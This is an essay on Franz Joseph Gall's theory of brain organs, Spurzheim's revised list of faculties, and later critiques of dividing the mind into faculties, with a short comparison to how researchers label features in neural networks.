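# Gall's brain organs and the mistaken division of the mind into faculties

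## Gall's theory of brain organs and the ideas needed to assess it

The German physician Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828) developed organology, a theory of mind and brain, in Vienna in the 1790s. He held that the mind is a collection of separate faculties, meaning innate propensities or talents, such as benevolence, musical ability or a memory for words, that vary in strength between people. He assigned each faculty its own organ, a part of the brain that served only that faculty. He also believed that a strong faculty had a large organ, and that a large organ raised a bump on the skull that a practised observer could see or feel. Most people know the theory as phrenology, but that name properly belongs to the popular movement that his former assistant Johann Spurzheim (1776–1832) and others built on it.

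Almost every detail of Gall's theory was wrong. According to the encyclopedia entry *Gall, Franz Joseph*, he was right about only one of the places in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to which he assigned a function. Yet the historian Robert M. Young begins his history of brain research, *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, with Gall, because later investigators all had to take some position on his idea that different parts of the brain do different things. To learn much from Gall's failure, we therefore need to assess the parts of his theory separately.

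### Gall and Spurzheim

Gall came from Tiefenbronn, a village in south-western Germany where his father was a merchant and mayor. His mother hoped he would become a priest, but he studied medicine at Strasbourg and then in Vienna, qualified in 1785 and built up a profitable private practice. He never held an academic post. In 1796 he began lecturing on the brain in his own house, and in December 1798 he published the principles of his theory as a letter in a literary magazine. Three years later Emperor Francis II banned the lectures, partly for fear that they encouraged materialism, which for the authorities meant denying the soul and with it religion and morality. The ban made Gall better known. The output of pamphlets about him doubled in 1802 and doubled again in each of the next two years, according to *The authority of human nature* (van Wyhe, 2002).

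Historians disagree about when Spurzheim joined Gall. Young describes him as Gall's colleague from 1800, while Eling and Finger (2022), in *Franz Joseph Gall on God and religion*, count him as Gall's assistant only from 1805. An 1833 obituary, *Death of Dr. Spurzheim*, may explain both dates. Spurzheim, a farmer's son from near Trier, first heard Gall lecture in 1800 and became his associate in 1804, after finishing his medical studies. In March 1805 the two men left Vienna for a lecture tour that Gall expected to last several months. They took a wax modeller, two monkeys and most of Gall's skulls. They visited more than fifty cities and in the autumn of 1807 reached Paris, where Gall stayed for the rest of his life.

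Gall's main work appeared in Paris in four volumes between 1810 and 1819. Only the first two carry Spurzheim's name, and according to van Wyhe, Gall wrote the text of those too. The two men had parted by about 1813. Spurzheim took the doctrine to Britain. He counted 35 organs to Gall's 27, as *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology* notes. The English naturalist Thomas Forster coined the word "phrenology" in 1815. Gall disliked it and used "organology" and later simply "the physiology of the brain".

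### Brain and mind before Gall

Scholars were assigning mental powers to parts of the brain long before Gall. Medieval scholars placed a short list of powers in the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities inside the brain. They usually put sensation and imagination at the front, reason in the middle and memory at the back. From the seventeenth century, anatomists began to assign the powers to the solid tissue around the ventricles instead, but the list hardly changed. In 1784 the physiologist Georg Prochaska reasoned that since the brain has so many differently shaped parts, it probably uses them for different purposes. He had in mind understanding, will, imagination and memory. He admitted that nobody knew which part served which power, and he thought the existing guesses very poor.

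Many of his contemporaries would not have gone even that far. The prevailing view in the 1790s was that of Albrecht von Haller, who thought the brain acted as a whole. Followers of Descartes regarded the mind as indivisible, so it could not be distributed among parts of the brain. People also disagreed about whether the brain housed the whole mind. Xavier Bichat, a leading French anatomist, still wrote in 1799 that the brain was the seat of the intellect but not of the passions.

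Gall also disagreed with philosophers in the tradition of John Locke and Étienne de Condillac about where mental differences come from. They derived the mind's abilities from sensation and experience, so that people began roughly equal and grew different through education and circumstance. Gall thought this could not account for the differences he saw between people, or between species. He also objected to the old list of faculties. Everyone except an idiot, he wrote, has attention, memory and judgement, yet people differ enormously in character. He could learn as little about a particular person from those powers as a naturalist could learn from weight and extension about what makes gold different from copper. He wanted faculties whose distribution would distinguish species and whose proportions would distinguish individuals.

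That aim was reasonable and new, and it also committed Gall to a list of faculties that looked much more like the words people use to describe each other.

### Gall's suppositions and the claims bundled in them

Gall rested the theory on four suppositions, which Young quotes from the English edition of 1835. In slightly plainer words they are:

1. Moral and intellectual faculties are innate.
2. Their exercise depends on the physical organization of the body.
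3. The brain is the organ of all the propensities, sentiments and faculties.
4. The brain consists of as many separate organs as there are essentially different faculties.

Gall's fifth claim concerns method. He held that, because only observation can reveal the organs and their positions, the shape of the skull must in most cases match the shape of the brain underneath. This wording hints that he assumed the match because he needed it. He could seldom get hold of the brains of remarkable people and had no good way to preserve those he did get, so he had to rely on skulls. Eling and Finger list other methods he used, including animal studies and autopsies, but find that he used this evidence only where it agreed with the skulls.

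The supposition that the brain is the organ of the whole mind, passions included, is the one that won. Even Pierre Flourens, the French physiologist who became Gall's most effective critic, conceded that the idea had existed before Gall and had reigned in science since. It can be set aside here, together with the general point that mental activity depends on the body. What remains in dispute comes down to four claims:

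- The mind has distinct faculties of the kind Gall listed.
- Each faculty has its own part of the brain.
- A larger part means a stronger faculty.
- The skull shows how large the part is.

None of the five suppositions mentions size outright, although reading a skull would be pointless without it. Gall's oldest example came from his boyhood, when he noticed that schoolmates who memorized passages easily had large, bulging eyes. W. W. Norton's *Franz Josef Gall* recounts that he later concluded that an organ of verbal memory lay in the frontal lobes directly behind the eyes, and that an unusually large one pushed the eyes forward. This explanation requires all four claims: that verbal memory exists, that it has a place in the brain, that this place is larger in good memorizers, and that its larger size is visible from outside.

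Some of Gall's claims could be false while others are true. An anatomist can settle whether the skull follows the shape of the brain without any view about the mind. If it does not, the brain could still contain an organ of verbal memory whose size matters. Size could also be irrelevant even if the organs were exactly where Gall put them. An error in the list of faculties would undermine much more of the theory. Suppose no single disposition makes people benevolent, and observers use the word for a mixture of habits, moods and calculations. Then there is no faculty for an organ of benevolence to serve, and it makes no sense to ask how big the organ is.

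Gall's evidence, though, ran in the other direction, because he typically inferred both a faculty and its organ from a match between a striking trait and a prominence on the skull. A mistake about skulls therefore removed most of his grounds for believing in the faculties, but it did not show that they were unreal. These two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse, and much of the argument over what was wrong with organology depends on distinguishing them.

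In the letter of 1798, Gall also reasoned that because aptitudes are independent of one another, they must have their seats in independent parts of the brain. This does not follow. Someone can be a strong swimmer and a poor dancer, even though swimming and dancing use the same legs.

### Decomposition and localization

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe how biologists explain what a complicated system does. Their vocabulary is useful for assessing Gall's theory, and Ylikoski summarizes their account in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*.

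A biologist can divide a system in two ways. Functional decomposition divides what the system does into component operations. Seeing a cup, for instance, might divide into detecting edges, registering colour, tracking movement and working out where the cup is. Structural decomposition divides the system into physical parts, as the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann did in 1909 when he mapped areas of the cortex by how stained nerve cells were distributed in it. Localization is the claim that a given part carries out a given operation. Localizations are guesses, and when one fails, the researcher learns that the division into operations was wrong or did not go far enough.

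The simplest kind is direct localization. The researcher assigns a whole ability, usually one that anybody can observe in behaviour, to one part without first breaking it down into operations. Ylikoski's standard examples are Gall's theory and the many later theories that posit a "centre" in the brain for a particular ability.

All of this assumes that the system can be broken down into manageable parts, a property that the economist Herbert Simon called near-decomposability in 1962. In *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, Bechtel repeats Simon's example of an insulated building whose rooms start at different temperatures and are well but imperfectly insulated from each other. Each room quickly reaches an even temperature, almost regardless of its neighbours, while heat leaks slowly between rooms until the whole building is at the same temperature.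 The parts of a nearly decomposable system behave like those rooms, so a researcher can study one part at a time over short periods and needs to consider only the overall effect of the others over long ones.

Brains meet this condition imperfectly. Bechtel points out that the visual system has as many connections running backwards through its supposed stages as forwards, and still more running sideways. Gall assumed much more independence between components than Simon did. His faculties were "essentially separate and independent", and Eling and Finger (2019), in *Franz Joseph Gall's non‐cortical faculties and their organs*, add that each had its own memory, so memory for music was separate from memory for words. This is close to full decomposability in Simon's scheme, where every component works alone and the whole is just the collection. Bechtel does not count such a system as a mechanism,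 because its parts do not cooperate to produce anything.

Organology barely begins to decompose the mind into operations, and it does even less to decompose the brain into parts, although it looks at first like a complete set of both decompositions with matching localizations. A faculty such as love of offspring is only a name for the observed behaviour, not an operation that contributes to some larger task. Gall was a gifted anatomist who traced nerve fibres through the brain when others were slicing it, and Flourens said that watching him dissect was like seeing the brain for the first time. But Gall used very little of that skill to identify his organs. Young finds that studying the brain directly and marking out definite areas on its surface played almost no part in the theory, and he quotes Spurzheim's remark that by 1800 Gall had not yet begun to examine the brain's structure. That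 is hard to take quite literally, since an assistant was already dissecting brains at Gall's lectures. Still, the principles were in print by 1798, and Gall himself insisted that he had made all his discoveries about function without the help of anatomy.

Suppose Gall had happened to be right that the organ of verbal memory sits behind the eyes. Physicians could then predict that a wound there would ruin a person's ability to recite. They still wouldn't know how someone who hears a line of verse on Monday can recite it in the right order on Friday. They wouldn't know what form the line is stored in, what keeps the words in sequence, or what starts the recital. The organ would have the same ability that the person was supposed to have, and that ability would still need explaining. In Ylikoski's terms, a successful direct localization identifies what produces an effect but not how. Young criticizes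 the same weakness more harshly, comparing Gall, who explains a mother's devotion by a large organ of love of offspring, to Molière's physician, who explained that opium brings sleep because it has a sleep-inducing tendency.

A correct direct localization can still be a good place to start. In 1881 Hermann Munk located basic vision in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, because animals with damage there lost their sight. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in that region in the 1960s, the cells seemed only to detect edges, so researchers looked further forward in the brain and found areas that respond to motion, colour and shape. The supposed seat of vision turned out to be one contributor among several, and the explanation improved each time someone divided the ability more finely. Gall could not make that kind of progress because, as Young says, his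 method let him collect supporting cases but gave him no way to find out that he was wrong.

### The same problem in neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, now face a version of this task. They can read every connection in a network they have access to, so they don't need to infer its structure from the outside, as Gall did with skulls. But they lack a division of the network into meaningful parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that the obvious structural pieces, such as single artificial neurons, often don't match any intelligible function, so researchers look for more abstract units.

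The feature, a direction or pattern in the network's internal activity, is a popular choice of unit. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the network kept mentioning the bridge when they strengthened that feature. The name "Golden Gate Bridge" is a feature label, a short description in human words that a person or another model attaches to the feature. Naming a feature after a bridge is fairly safe, but other labels come from folk psychology, the everyday vocabulary for minds, which includes words like fear, honesty and greed. Gall drew many of his faculties from the same vocabulary.

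If organology failed, did it fail worse in its claims about skulls, sizes and places in the brain, or in its list of the faculties that those places were supposed to serve? And does a researcher who names the features of a neural network after everyday mental concepts risk the same failure?

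## How Gall and Spurzheim drew up their list of faculties

Gall's list began when he noticed that schoolmates with bulging eyes had good memories. He later saw the same pairing among fellow students at university and could not believe that it was chance. In a passage Young quotes, Gall then supposed that if a good memory showed on the outside of the head, other talents might too. From then on he studied the head of anyone who stood out for any quality. He connected the shape of the head to the brain only as a medical student. His teachers explained what the muscles and viscera did but could not explain the parts of the brain, and Gall decided that heads differ in shape because brains do.

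### From schoolmates to a procedure

Several years of failure followed. Spurzheim recalls them in *The Physiognomical System of Drs. Gall and Spurzheim*, his 1815 book introducing the doctrine to English readers. Gall first looked for organs of memory, judgement and imagination, the powers that philosophers wrote about, and tried to match them to the form and size of the whole head. When that failed, he tried to match the whole head to people's favourite occupations instead. For a while he believed that great mechanics had faces as wide at the jaw as at the forehead, and that great musicians had triangular foreheads. He gave this up too when he met exceptions, because he thought a law of nature could not have any.

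Gall could drop an idea when cases contradicted it. He concluded from these failures that he should look at particular parts of the head and stop looking for general powers.

Gall objected that everybody has the general powers, such as memory, and Spurzheim added an argument of his own. People remember some kinds of thing well and others badly, which they would not do if the brain had a single organ of memory. Similarly, a poet with a rich imagination may be unable to invent a machine. Spurzheim compared memory to secretion. The liver makes bile and other glands make saliva or tears, but no organ secretes in general, and "secretion" is only the word for what they have in common. He thought there was likewise a memory for tunes and a memory for places, but no general organ of memory.

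This is a decent argument against a single organ of memory, but it doesn't show how many kinds of memory there are or where one ends and the next begins. A person might remember tunes better than faces because of practice or interest, even if both depend on the same organ. Gall needed another way to decide what counted as one faculty, and he did it by comparing the shapes of heads.

Gall looked first for people with one extreme talent and otherwise ordinary abilities. He expected the organ to be easiest to see in them, and he thought that they alone resisted the influence of education, so their talent must be inborn. He also wanted people with little schooling, because they were worse at hiding their characters. As physician to Vienna's institution for the deaf and dumb, he could watch patients whom teaching had barely influenced. He also invited coachmen, porters and poor boys to his house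 and got them to talk about themselves. Some liked to brawl, and others avoided any dispute. Gall compared the two groups' heads, decided that the brawlers' were fuller just behind the ears, and placed the organ of courage there.

When Gall found someone suitable, he took a plaster cast of the head without its hair. He then set the casts of people with the same talent side by side and looked for a shared prominence. According to Spurzheim, Gall sometimes looked for weeks without seeing any difference, and at other times picked out an organ almost without thinking. Spurzheim offers this as proof of how much training the eye needs. But Gall already knew whose heads they were, so he may have seen what he hoped to see.

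Gall was at his most careful in identifying the organ of circumspection. He knew a clergyman so afraid of misstating anything that he said everything several times, and a lawyer so indecisive that he was nicknamed Cacadubio. The two men seemed to have nothing else in common, except that both had heads that bulged at the middle of the sides. Comparing people who differ in everything except the trait of interest is a sensible way to search for its cause. But Gall chose both the trait and the place on the head after looking, when two such men share more than one trait and their heads could happen to match in any of a great many places.

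Gall also started from bumps and looked for the faculties that matched them. If he saw a distinct bump on a stranger, he would stop the person and ask about their character. He found the faculty of love of offspring by starting from a bump. He had noticed that the back of the head stuck out further in women, children and monkeys than in men, but he could not explain it until a clergyman at one of his lectures pointed out that women and female monkeys are both devoted to their young. The blog Neurocritic highlights this episode from a 2016 table by Eling, Finger and the neuropsychologist Harry Whitaker that lists how Gall discovered each faculty. Children had the same prominence despite having no offspring, and Gall's followers explained this by pointing to the way little girls play with dolls.

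Gall's last step was to look for confirmation. He sought people who lacked the talent and had a flat place where others had a bump. He also collected skulls, preferably from people whose heads he had already cast, and compared animal species. On their travels, he and Spurzheim visited schools, prisons and hospitals for the insane. Spurzheim calls the number of facts they collected immense, though he admits that several organs were still conjectural. Neither man gave much weight to evidence from brain injuries. Spurzheim calls it very uncertain and allows it only a secondary role.

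Gall's treatment of poetry shows how much he relied on bumps on the skull to decide what counted as a faculty. For a long time he thought that a poet needed several faculties at once, such as judgement, taste, enthusiasm and a gift for metaphor. He abandoned this modest but real analysis when he became convinced that poets shared a prominence a little above the temples, and from then on he treated poetic talent as a single faculty.

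### The twenty-seven faculties

Flourens's attack on the doctrine, *Phrenology Examined* (published in English in 1846), fits the final list into one sentence. Gall arranged the faculties in order from the most primitive to the most exalted. According to the teaching page *Franz Joseph Galt, Phrenology* (the misspelling is in its title), he thought that people share the first nineteen with other animals and that only people have the last eight. The right-hand column below gives the nearest equivalent in Spurzheim's revised list of 1815.

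| | Gall's faculty | Shared with animals | Spurzheim, 1815 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instinct of reproduction | yes | Amativeness |
| 2 | Love of offspring | yes | Philoprogenitiveness |
| 3 | Friendship | yes | Adhesiveness |
| 4 | Self-defence, courage | yes | Combativeness |
| 5 | Carnivorous instinct, disposition to murder | yes | Destructiveness |
| 6 | Cunning | yes | Secretiveness |
| 7 | Sense of property | yes | Covetiveness |
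| 8 | Pride | yes | Self-love |
| 9 | Vanity | yes | Approbation |
| 10 | Circumspection | yes | Cautiousness |
| 11 | Memory for things | yes | Individuality |
| 12 | Sense of locality | yes | Space |
| 13 | Sense of persons | yes | Form |
| 14 | Memory for words | yes | Language |
| 15 | Sense of language | yes | Language |
| 16 | Sense of colours | yes | Colour |
| 17 | Sense of sounds, music | yes | Tune |
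| 18 | Sense of numbers | yes | Number |
| 19 | Sense of mechanics | yes | Constructiveness |
| 20 | Comparative sagacity | no | Comparison |
| 21 | Metaphysical genius | no | Causality |
| 22 | Sarcasm, wit | no | Wit |
| 23 | Poetic talent | no | Ideality |
| 24 | Benevolence | no | Benevolence |
| 25 | Imitation | no | Imitation |
| 26 | Religion | no | Veneration |
| 27 | Firmness | no | Firmness |

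The entries are of very different kinds. Reproduction is a biological drive, the sense of colours is close to an ordinary perceptual ability, and wit is a trait that people admire in company. Gall had doubts about some of them. Flourens quotes him conceding that firmness is a "mode-of-being" rather than an inclination or a faculty, and leaving readers to decide whether to call the faculty behind pride a sense of elevation or self-esteem.

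Gall meant "elevation" literally. He attributed human pride and some animals' preference for living at great heights to the same organ. In support, he pointed out that proud children stand on tiptoe and climb on chairs, that kings sit on raised thrones, and that people speak of an elevated station and of low extraction. With the last example, he was treating a figure of speech as evidence that people and animals such as the chamois exercise the same faculty.

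Gall's list also changed before he published it. His letter of 1798 named no faculties, and he printed nothing more on the subject until 1810, so Eling and Finger reconstruct the earlier versions from books by people who had attended his lectures or read notes taken at them. An account from 1802 lists 22 faculties, a Dutch one from 1804 lists 30, and a minister who heard Gall in Amsterdam in 1806 reported 27, the final number.

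Gall placed the organs of some early faculties well below the cortex. Two physicians who heard him in Vienna in the 1790s reported an organ for tenacity of life in the medulla oblongata, the part of the brain that joins the spinal cord. One argument for it was that cutting the medulla is the quickest way to kill an animal. Gall was also considering an organ of self-preservation a little further forward, because he had seen damage there in people who had killed themselves. He placed a third organ, for the choice of food, in four small mounds in the midbrain, arguing that the front pair was larger in meat-eaters, the back pair was larger in grazing animals, and the two pairs were equal in animals that eat everything.

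Gall had dropped these organs from his list by the time he lectured in Berlin in 1805. He still covered some of their subject matter under the carnivorous instinct, where he included the choice of food and discussed suicide. Several of the early accounts also mention an organ of "vital force". In Amsterdam Gall denied that he had ever accepted such an organ, and Eling and Finger think his listeners may have misunderstood him.

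### Theft, murder and good nature

Gall goes through the organs in two of the six volumes of *On the functions of the brain and of each of its parts* (English edition, 1835). His accounts of three organs show how he used his cases.

The sense of property started as an organ of theft. Gall studied pickpockets and other habitual thieves, and was most impressed by people who had no reason to steal. One young man from an excellent family could not stop robbing his relations and friends. He joined the army hoping that discipline would cure him, but stole in the barracks. He then studied theology and became a Capuchin friar, but stole in the monastery. He hated the vice, and people thought well of him in every other way. Gall reasoned that neither poverty nor a bad upbringing could explain such a case, so the propensity had to be innate. He placed its organ in a ridge running from the organ of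 cunning towards the outer edge of the eyebrow.

Lawyers objected that nobody could be born with an urge to steal, since property exists only by law. Gall answered that human beings naturally live in communities and have a feeling for what is their own, and that even dogs hide food. This is a fair reply, but it is about owning things rather than stealing them. The friar may have wanted things more than other people do. He may also have wanted them about as much but lacked something that holds others back, or he may have enjoyed the risk. Gall's evidence that habitual thieves had a certain bump fits all three explanations equally well. He settled on a strong desire for property because he assumed that an extreme action comes from an unusually strong form of an ordinary inclination.

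Some of the confirming evidence was even weaker. Spurzheim cites the anatomist Johann Blumenbach's description of Kalmyk skulls as very broad around this organ, and adds that everyone admits the Kalmyks are inclined to steal. He relied on this prejudice without anyone having observed a thief.

Murder came to Gall by way of animals. He drew a vertical line upwards from the opening of the ear on the skulls of meat-eating and plant-eating species, and saw that the part behind the line was much larger in the meat-eaters. Some time later he examined the skulls of two assassins and found them unusually large in the same region, so he began to speak of an organ of murder. He also had in mind a student who liked to torture animals, and an apothecary who had given up his trade to become a public executioner. (Spurzheim maintains that Gall found every organ in people first and none in animals, which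 is hard to square with this one.)

The name troubled Gall, who did not believe that nature had meant human beings to murder. He settled on "carnivorous instinct", but kept "disposition to murder" beside it. Eling and Finger quote the passage in which he separates the urge to kill from hunger. He observes that weasels and tigers kill far more than they eat, while some dogs like meat best but show no wish to harm the birds, mice and hares around them. This is a good observation about animals, because if two creatures with the same diet differ in how readily they kill, appetite alone cannot explain the difference.

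The assassins are the first problem with Gall's reasoning. People murder for money, out of jealousy, in fear and on orders, and most of these motives have no counterpart in a weasel. The executioner killed for wages. Gall assumed that the weasel, the student and the executioner acted from the same cause because an observer could describe each of them as killing or hurting something.

*Physiognomy and Craniology*, an early English list, calls benevolence "good-nature" and places it in the centre of the upper forehead. Gall took much of his evidence from large families in which some of the children were kind and others cruel and treacherous. He found a prominence at that spot in the kind ones. He found the same fullness in timid, peaceable animals, and a flattening or hollow in fierce ones and in men known for cruelty. At his lectures he went from human heads to those of dogs, horses and wolves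 to show this. Peasants seemed to agree, since Spurzheim reports that they put horses with large foreheads at the head of the team because such horses are more docile.

Comparing siblings was clever because it holds much of their upbringing constant. But the resulting faculty, benevolence, fits badly with the rest of the list. Gall counted it among the eight faculties that only humans have, although some of his evidence came from animals. In Gall's scheme, a man could also be cruel because of a large organ of murder, a small organ of benevolence, or both. Gall never explained why kindness and cruelty needed two faculties when he assigned other opposites, such as bravery and cowardice, to a single one.

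Gall's organ of kindness also covered pity, hospitality, the sense of justice and conscience. A judge who sentences a man she pities is following her sense of justice against her pity, and it is difficult to see how a single faculty, strong or weak, could produce that conflict. Flourens objected in particular to the inclusion of conscience, which Spurzheim had already removed.

### Spurzheim's revision

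Spurzheim believed that Gall had located the organs correctly but misnamed them. Gall had looked for born mathematicians, thieves, murderers and poets, and so named organs of mathematics, theft, murder and poetry. Spurzheim thought Gall had to start with what people do, as anyone who studies character must. In his view, the mistake was to name the organs at that stage, because an action seldom comes from a single faculty. Many of the most striking actions are abuses, which happen when one faculty is very strong and the others fail to direct it. He added that drunkenness also depends on something in a person's constitution, yet nobody proposed an organ of drunkenness.

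He agreed, for example, that people who had stolen since infancy, despite careful education and severe punishment, had one part of the brain unusually large. But many people with the same part equally large had never stolen anything. He concluded that the organ's function was not stealing itself but something that led to theft in some people and to thrift or collecting in others, depending on the rest of their character.

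This is the best criticism of the list from inside the movement, and it comes close to functional decomposition. On this view, a visible action is the joint product of several components, none of which need resemble it. If Spurzheim had followed this idea through, he would have had to ask what each component contributes.

Spurzheim mostly invented new words for the faculties. In his 1815 preface he apologizes to English readers for them and explains his rule that a name should refer to the faculty itself and never to a particular action, whether that action is a proper use of the faculty or an excess of it. For propensities he joined "-ive", which he took to mean the quality of producing something, to "-ness", for the abstract state. The organ of murder became "destructiveness", and the organ of theft became "covetiveness" and later "acquisitiveness". He rejected "attachment" because it names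 only the effect of a faculty, and chose "adhesiveness" for the faculty that produces the effect, partly because "attachiveness" sounded worse. "Philoprogenitiveness" is the faculty of producing love of offspring.

Most of the new names have the same problem. Spurzheim defines combativeness as the propensity to combat and secretiveness as the propensity to conceal, so both names still refer to an action. Destructiveness is much broader than murder, but only because it covers more actions. It was supposed to make people bite, scratch, tear, burn, strangle and poison, among other things. A child tearing up a book and a poisoner waiting weeks for an opportunity both end up destroying something, but the new name gives no reason to think they have anything else in common.

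In one case Spurzheim did reconsider the evidence. Gall had discovered the organ of cunning in a man who was deep in debt and managed his affairs so skilfully that none of his creditors knew about the others. Spurzheim thought that cunning required some intelligence and so could not be a simple propensity. In his view, the debtor had a natural aptitude for hiding things, and his understanding supplied the rest of the skill. Whether or not this is true of the debtor, it splits a complicated performance into two contributions, which very few entries in either man's list do.

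The renaming also made the doctrine harder to contradict. An honest man with a large organ of theft plainly counted against Gall's system, but if the organ was one of covetiveness, the man's other faculties might be keeping the propensity in check. Spurzheim's version was more sensible, since he was right that character works through combinations, but he had no independent way to tell which combination a person had. He opens the book by denying that the system could ever predict what a particular person will do.

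Spurzheim's second change was to group the faculties. Gall had refused to do so because he thought that every organ worked in the same ways, with its own perception, memory, judgement and imagination. Flourens made fun of the idea that every head contained twenty-seven memories and twenty-seven imaginations. Spurzheim gave most of this up. He divided the mind into feelings and intellect. Feelings could be propensities, which simply incline a creature to do something, or sentiments, which add an emotion of their own, as self-love and compassion do. Intellect comprised "knowing" faculties, which register the qualities of objects, and "reflecting" ones, which compare. Only the intellectual faculties had memory and judgement. Spurzheim thus changed what a faculty was supposed to be without examining any more heads. He did it by thinking about the concepts, which was more or less what Gall had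 blamed philosophers for doing.

The third change was to the number of faculties. Spurzheim combined Gall's two faculties for words and language, which left 26, then added inhabitiveness, hope, conscientiousness, size, weight, order and time, for a total of 33. Most of the additions came from dividing what Gall had kept together. Spurzheim separated the love of heights from pride and made it inhabitiveness, the attachment of animals to a particular kind of dwelling place. He also separated order and time from the sense of numbers, and conscientiousness from benevolence. Marvellousness (a taste for the supernatural) and eventuality (an interest in events) later brought the mature phrenological list to 35.

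Several of these divisions are improvements. Pride, for example, does seem to have little to do with altitude. But neither man had a rule for when to stop dividing. If order and time could be separated from the sense of numbers, then presumably so could counting and multiplication, and constructiveness could be divided into as many faculties as there are crafts.

### Where the names came from

Historians and scientists disagree about where the list came from. Young holds that Gall derived his faculties from observation. Gall's innovation, in Young's view, was to replace philosophers' speculative categories with ones based on the talents and conduct of actual people and animals. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack says the faculties came from Thomas Reid and Dugald Stewart, the leading Scottish philosophers of mind in the late eighteenth century.

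Much of the evidence favours Young. Gall did begin with the philosophers' powers, but he dropped them when he could not find them in heads. The organs he proposed in Vienna for tenacity of life and the choice of food came from slaughtered animals and comparative anatomy, and his link between pride and the habits of the chamois is unlikely to have come from a moral philosopher. Young also reads Reid and Stewart as describing the operations of a mind in general, whereas Gall wanted to know what part each faculty plays in the life of a particular creature.

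That contrast is slightly overstated. Reid also wrote about parental affection, friendship, pity and the desire for esteem, all of which closely resemble faculties on Gall's list, so the resemblance Poldrack points to is real. Young's view also calls for caution because the stories of discovery come mostly from Gall himself, long after the event. If the people who took notes in Vienna heard him correctly about the vital force, Gall could be quite wrong about what had once been on his own list.

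Even so, a resemblance between two lists is poor evidence that one man copied the other. Anyone cataloguing human character in a European language around 1800 would include courage, vanity, friendship and kindness, because those were the words available. That seems the most likely explanation, and it leaves Young half right. Gall observed people as few philosophers had done, and his observations largely determined which traits he took up. But he found his subjects by reputation. The lawyer already had his nickname, and the coachmen already knew which of them were bullies and which were cowards. By the time Gall felt a head, somebody had usually described its owner to him in ordinary words.

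## What it means to divide the mind wrongly

Gall took most of his faculties from words that people already used to describe one another. That does not make his list wrong, since scientists have made a lot of progress by starting from ordinary words such as "memory" and "vision". But the list needs more support than the undisputed fact that some people are kind, thievish, or good at reciting verse.

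A list of faculties is a theory about the mechanisms behind people's abilities, so two psychologists can agree about everything a mind does and still disagree about its faculties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrates the difference between abilities and faculties with arithmetic in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A person can add one and one, one and two, and so on without end. Each of these is an ability, but nobody would posit a separate faculty for each sum.

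A functional decomposition is mistaken when the system does not carry out the listed operations as distinct components of its work. A student who has only seen pocket calculators used by a shopkeeper adding prices and a builder adding lengths might decide that a calculator contains a money-adder and a length-adder. Every sum the student watches will fit this theory, but it is false because the calculator uses the same circuit for adding whatever the numbers represent.

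### Other ways such a theory can fail

The student might instead be right that there is a circuit for adding but wrong about where it is. Moving the label corrects this error of place. Franz (1912) recalls in *New Phrenology* that some anatomists in Gall's day took the cerebellum, the ridged mass at the lower back of the brain, for the seat of memory. If they were wrong only about the location, they could have kept memory on their list and looked for it somewhere else.

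Bad measurement is a separate problem. Gall's skull readings are the obvious example, but the American psychologist William James points out in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that phrenologists could not measure the faculties properly either. He doubts that anyone can say whether even his own brothers have well-developed perceptions of weight and time. James also saw that good measurements would not have rescued the theory. He was willing to believe that prominent eyes often accompany verbal skill, just as a firm jaw often accompanies energy, but nobody concludes that the jaw is the organ of the will. A physical sign can reliably indicate a trait even if the organ inferred from it does not exist.

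The remaining possibility is that the system has no separable parts. Until 1870, according to James, most physiologists accepted Flourens's conclusion from experiments on pigeons that the hemispheres of the brain carry out each of their functions as a whole. Then Eduard Hitzig showed that applying an electric current to particular places on a dog's cortex produces particular movements. That did not settle the matter for mental functions, and in 1912 the American psychologist Franz still argued that mental processes come from the activity of the whole brain. He pointed out that injuries in widely separated places can abolish the same mental process. He also cited operations in which surgeons cut two motor nerves and joined each to the other's far end. Movement could return after a period of paralysis, although nobody had any reason to think that the connections inside the brain had changed.

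If Franz was right, a better list of faculties than Gall's would be no easier to match with places in the brain. It could still be better, since the same cells might carry out different operations at different times. Franz compared the brain to a city, where an observer can map the houses and count the travellers on each road without learning why anyone is travelling. Evidence that mental functions have no fixed places therefore doesn't show that there are no distinct functions.

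A mistaken division of the mind differs from other errors because correcting it requires changing the list of faculties. A better map of the brain or a better instrument won't fix it.

### The organ of love for children

James gave the best-known argument that Gall's list needed changing. If a man asks why he likes children, a phrenologist might answer that he has a large organ of philoprogenitiveness, Spurzheim's name for the love of offspring. James objects that this only renames the man's fondness, without explaining what it consists of or how a piece of brain could produce it.

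James then argues that to explain how mind and brain correspond, psychologists must first reduce something as complicated as the love of children to its mental elements, and brain scientists must find out what the brain's elements do. Only then can anyone show how the two sets of elements correspond. Phrenologists tried to match mind and brain without doing either first, and they got elements right only by occasional coincidence.

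James objects partly that a phrenological faculty is so large that exercising it takes nearly a whole mind. He describes the faculties as "fully equipped persons in a particular mental attitude". An organ for the love of children would have to recognize a child, remember it, notice when it was in danger and decide what to do. James quotes the German philosopher Friedrich Lange, who compared the doctrine to a parliament of little men, each with a single idea that he never stops pressing. Lange also told a story about a pastor who spent hours explaining to the peasants in his parish how a locomotive works. When he had finished, they said there must be a horse inside, which would account for the motion but would itself need explaining.

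James's demand for elements is more convincing than the elements he offered. He describes the view that mind and brain both consist of simple sensory and motor units joined by association, calling it a useful hypothesis but promising to criticize it later. Fodor regards the attempt to build minds out of associations as brilliant but doomed. That doesn't weaken the objection to Gall, because one can reject a horse as the explanation of a locomotive without knowing about pistons.

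### Classification and explanation

Young similarly argues that Gall used "function" as a heading for a group of related behaviours and then treated the heading as their cause, which confuses classification with explanation. Young notes that the complaint against faculties goes back to Galen, and that Descartes and Locke repeated it long before Gall. Dietrich (2024), in *Where in the brain is creativity?*, uses the modern term "reification" for treating an abstract concept as a concrete thing.

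Critics often call this kind of explanation circular. A mother is said to love her children because she has a strong faculty of love of offspring, but the evidence for the faculty is that she loves her children. Gall's version was not quite as circular, since he thought the shape of her head was separate evidence. His explanation was therefore a testable claim about her skull and brain, but it had almost no content as a claim about her mind.

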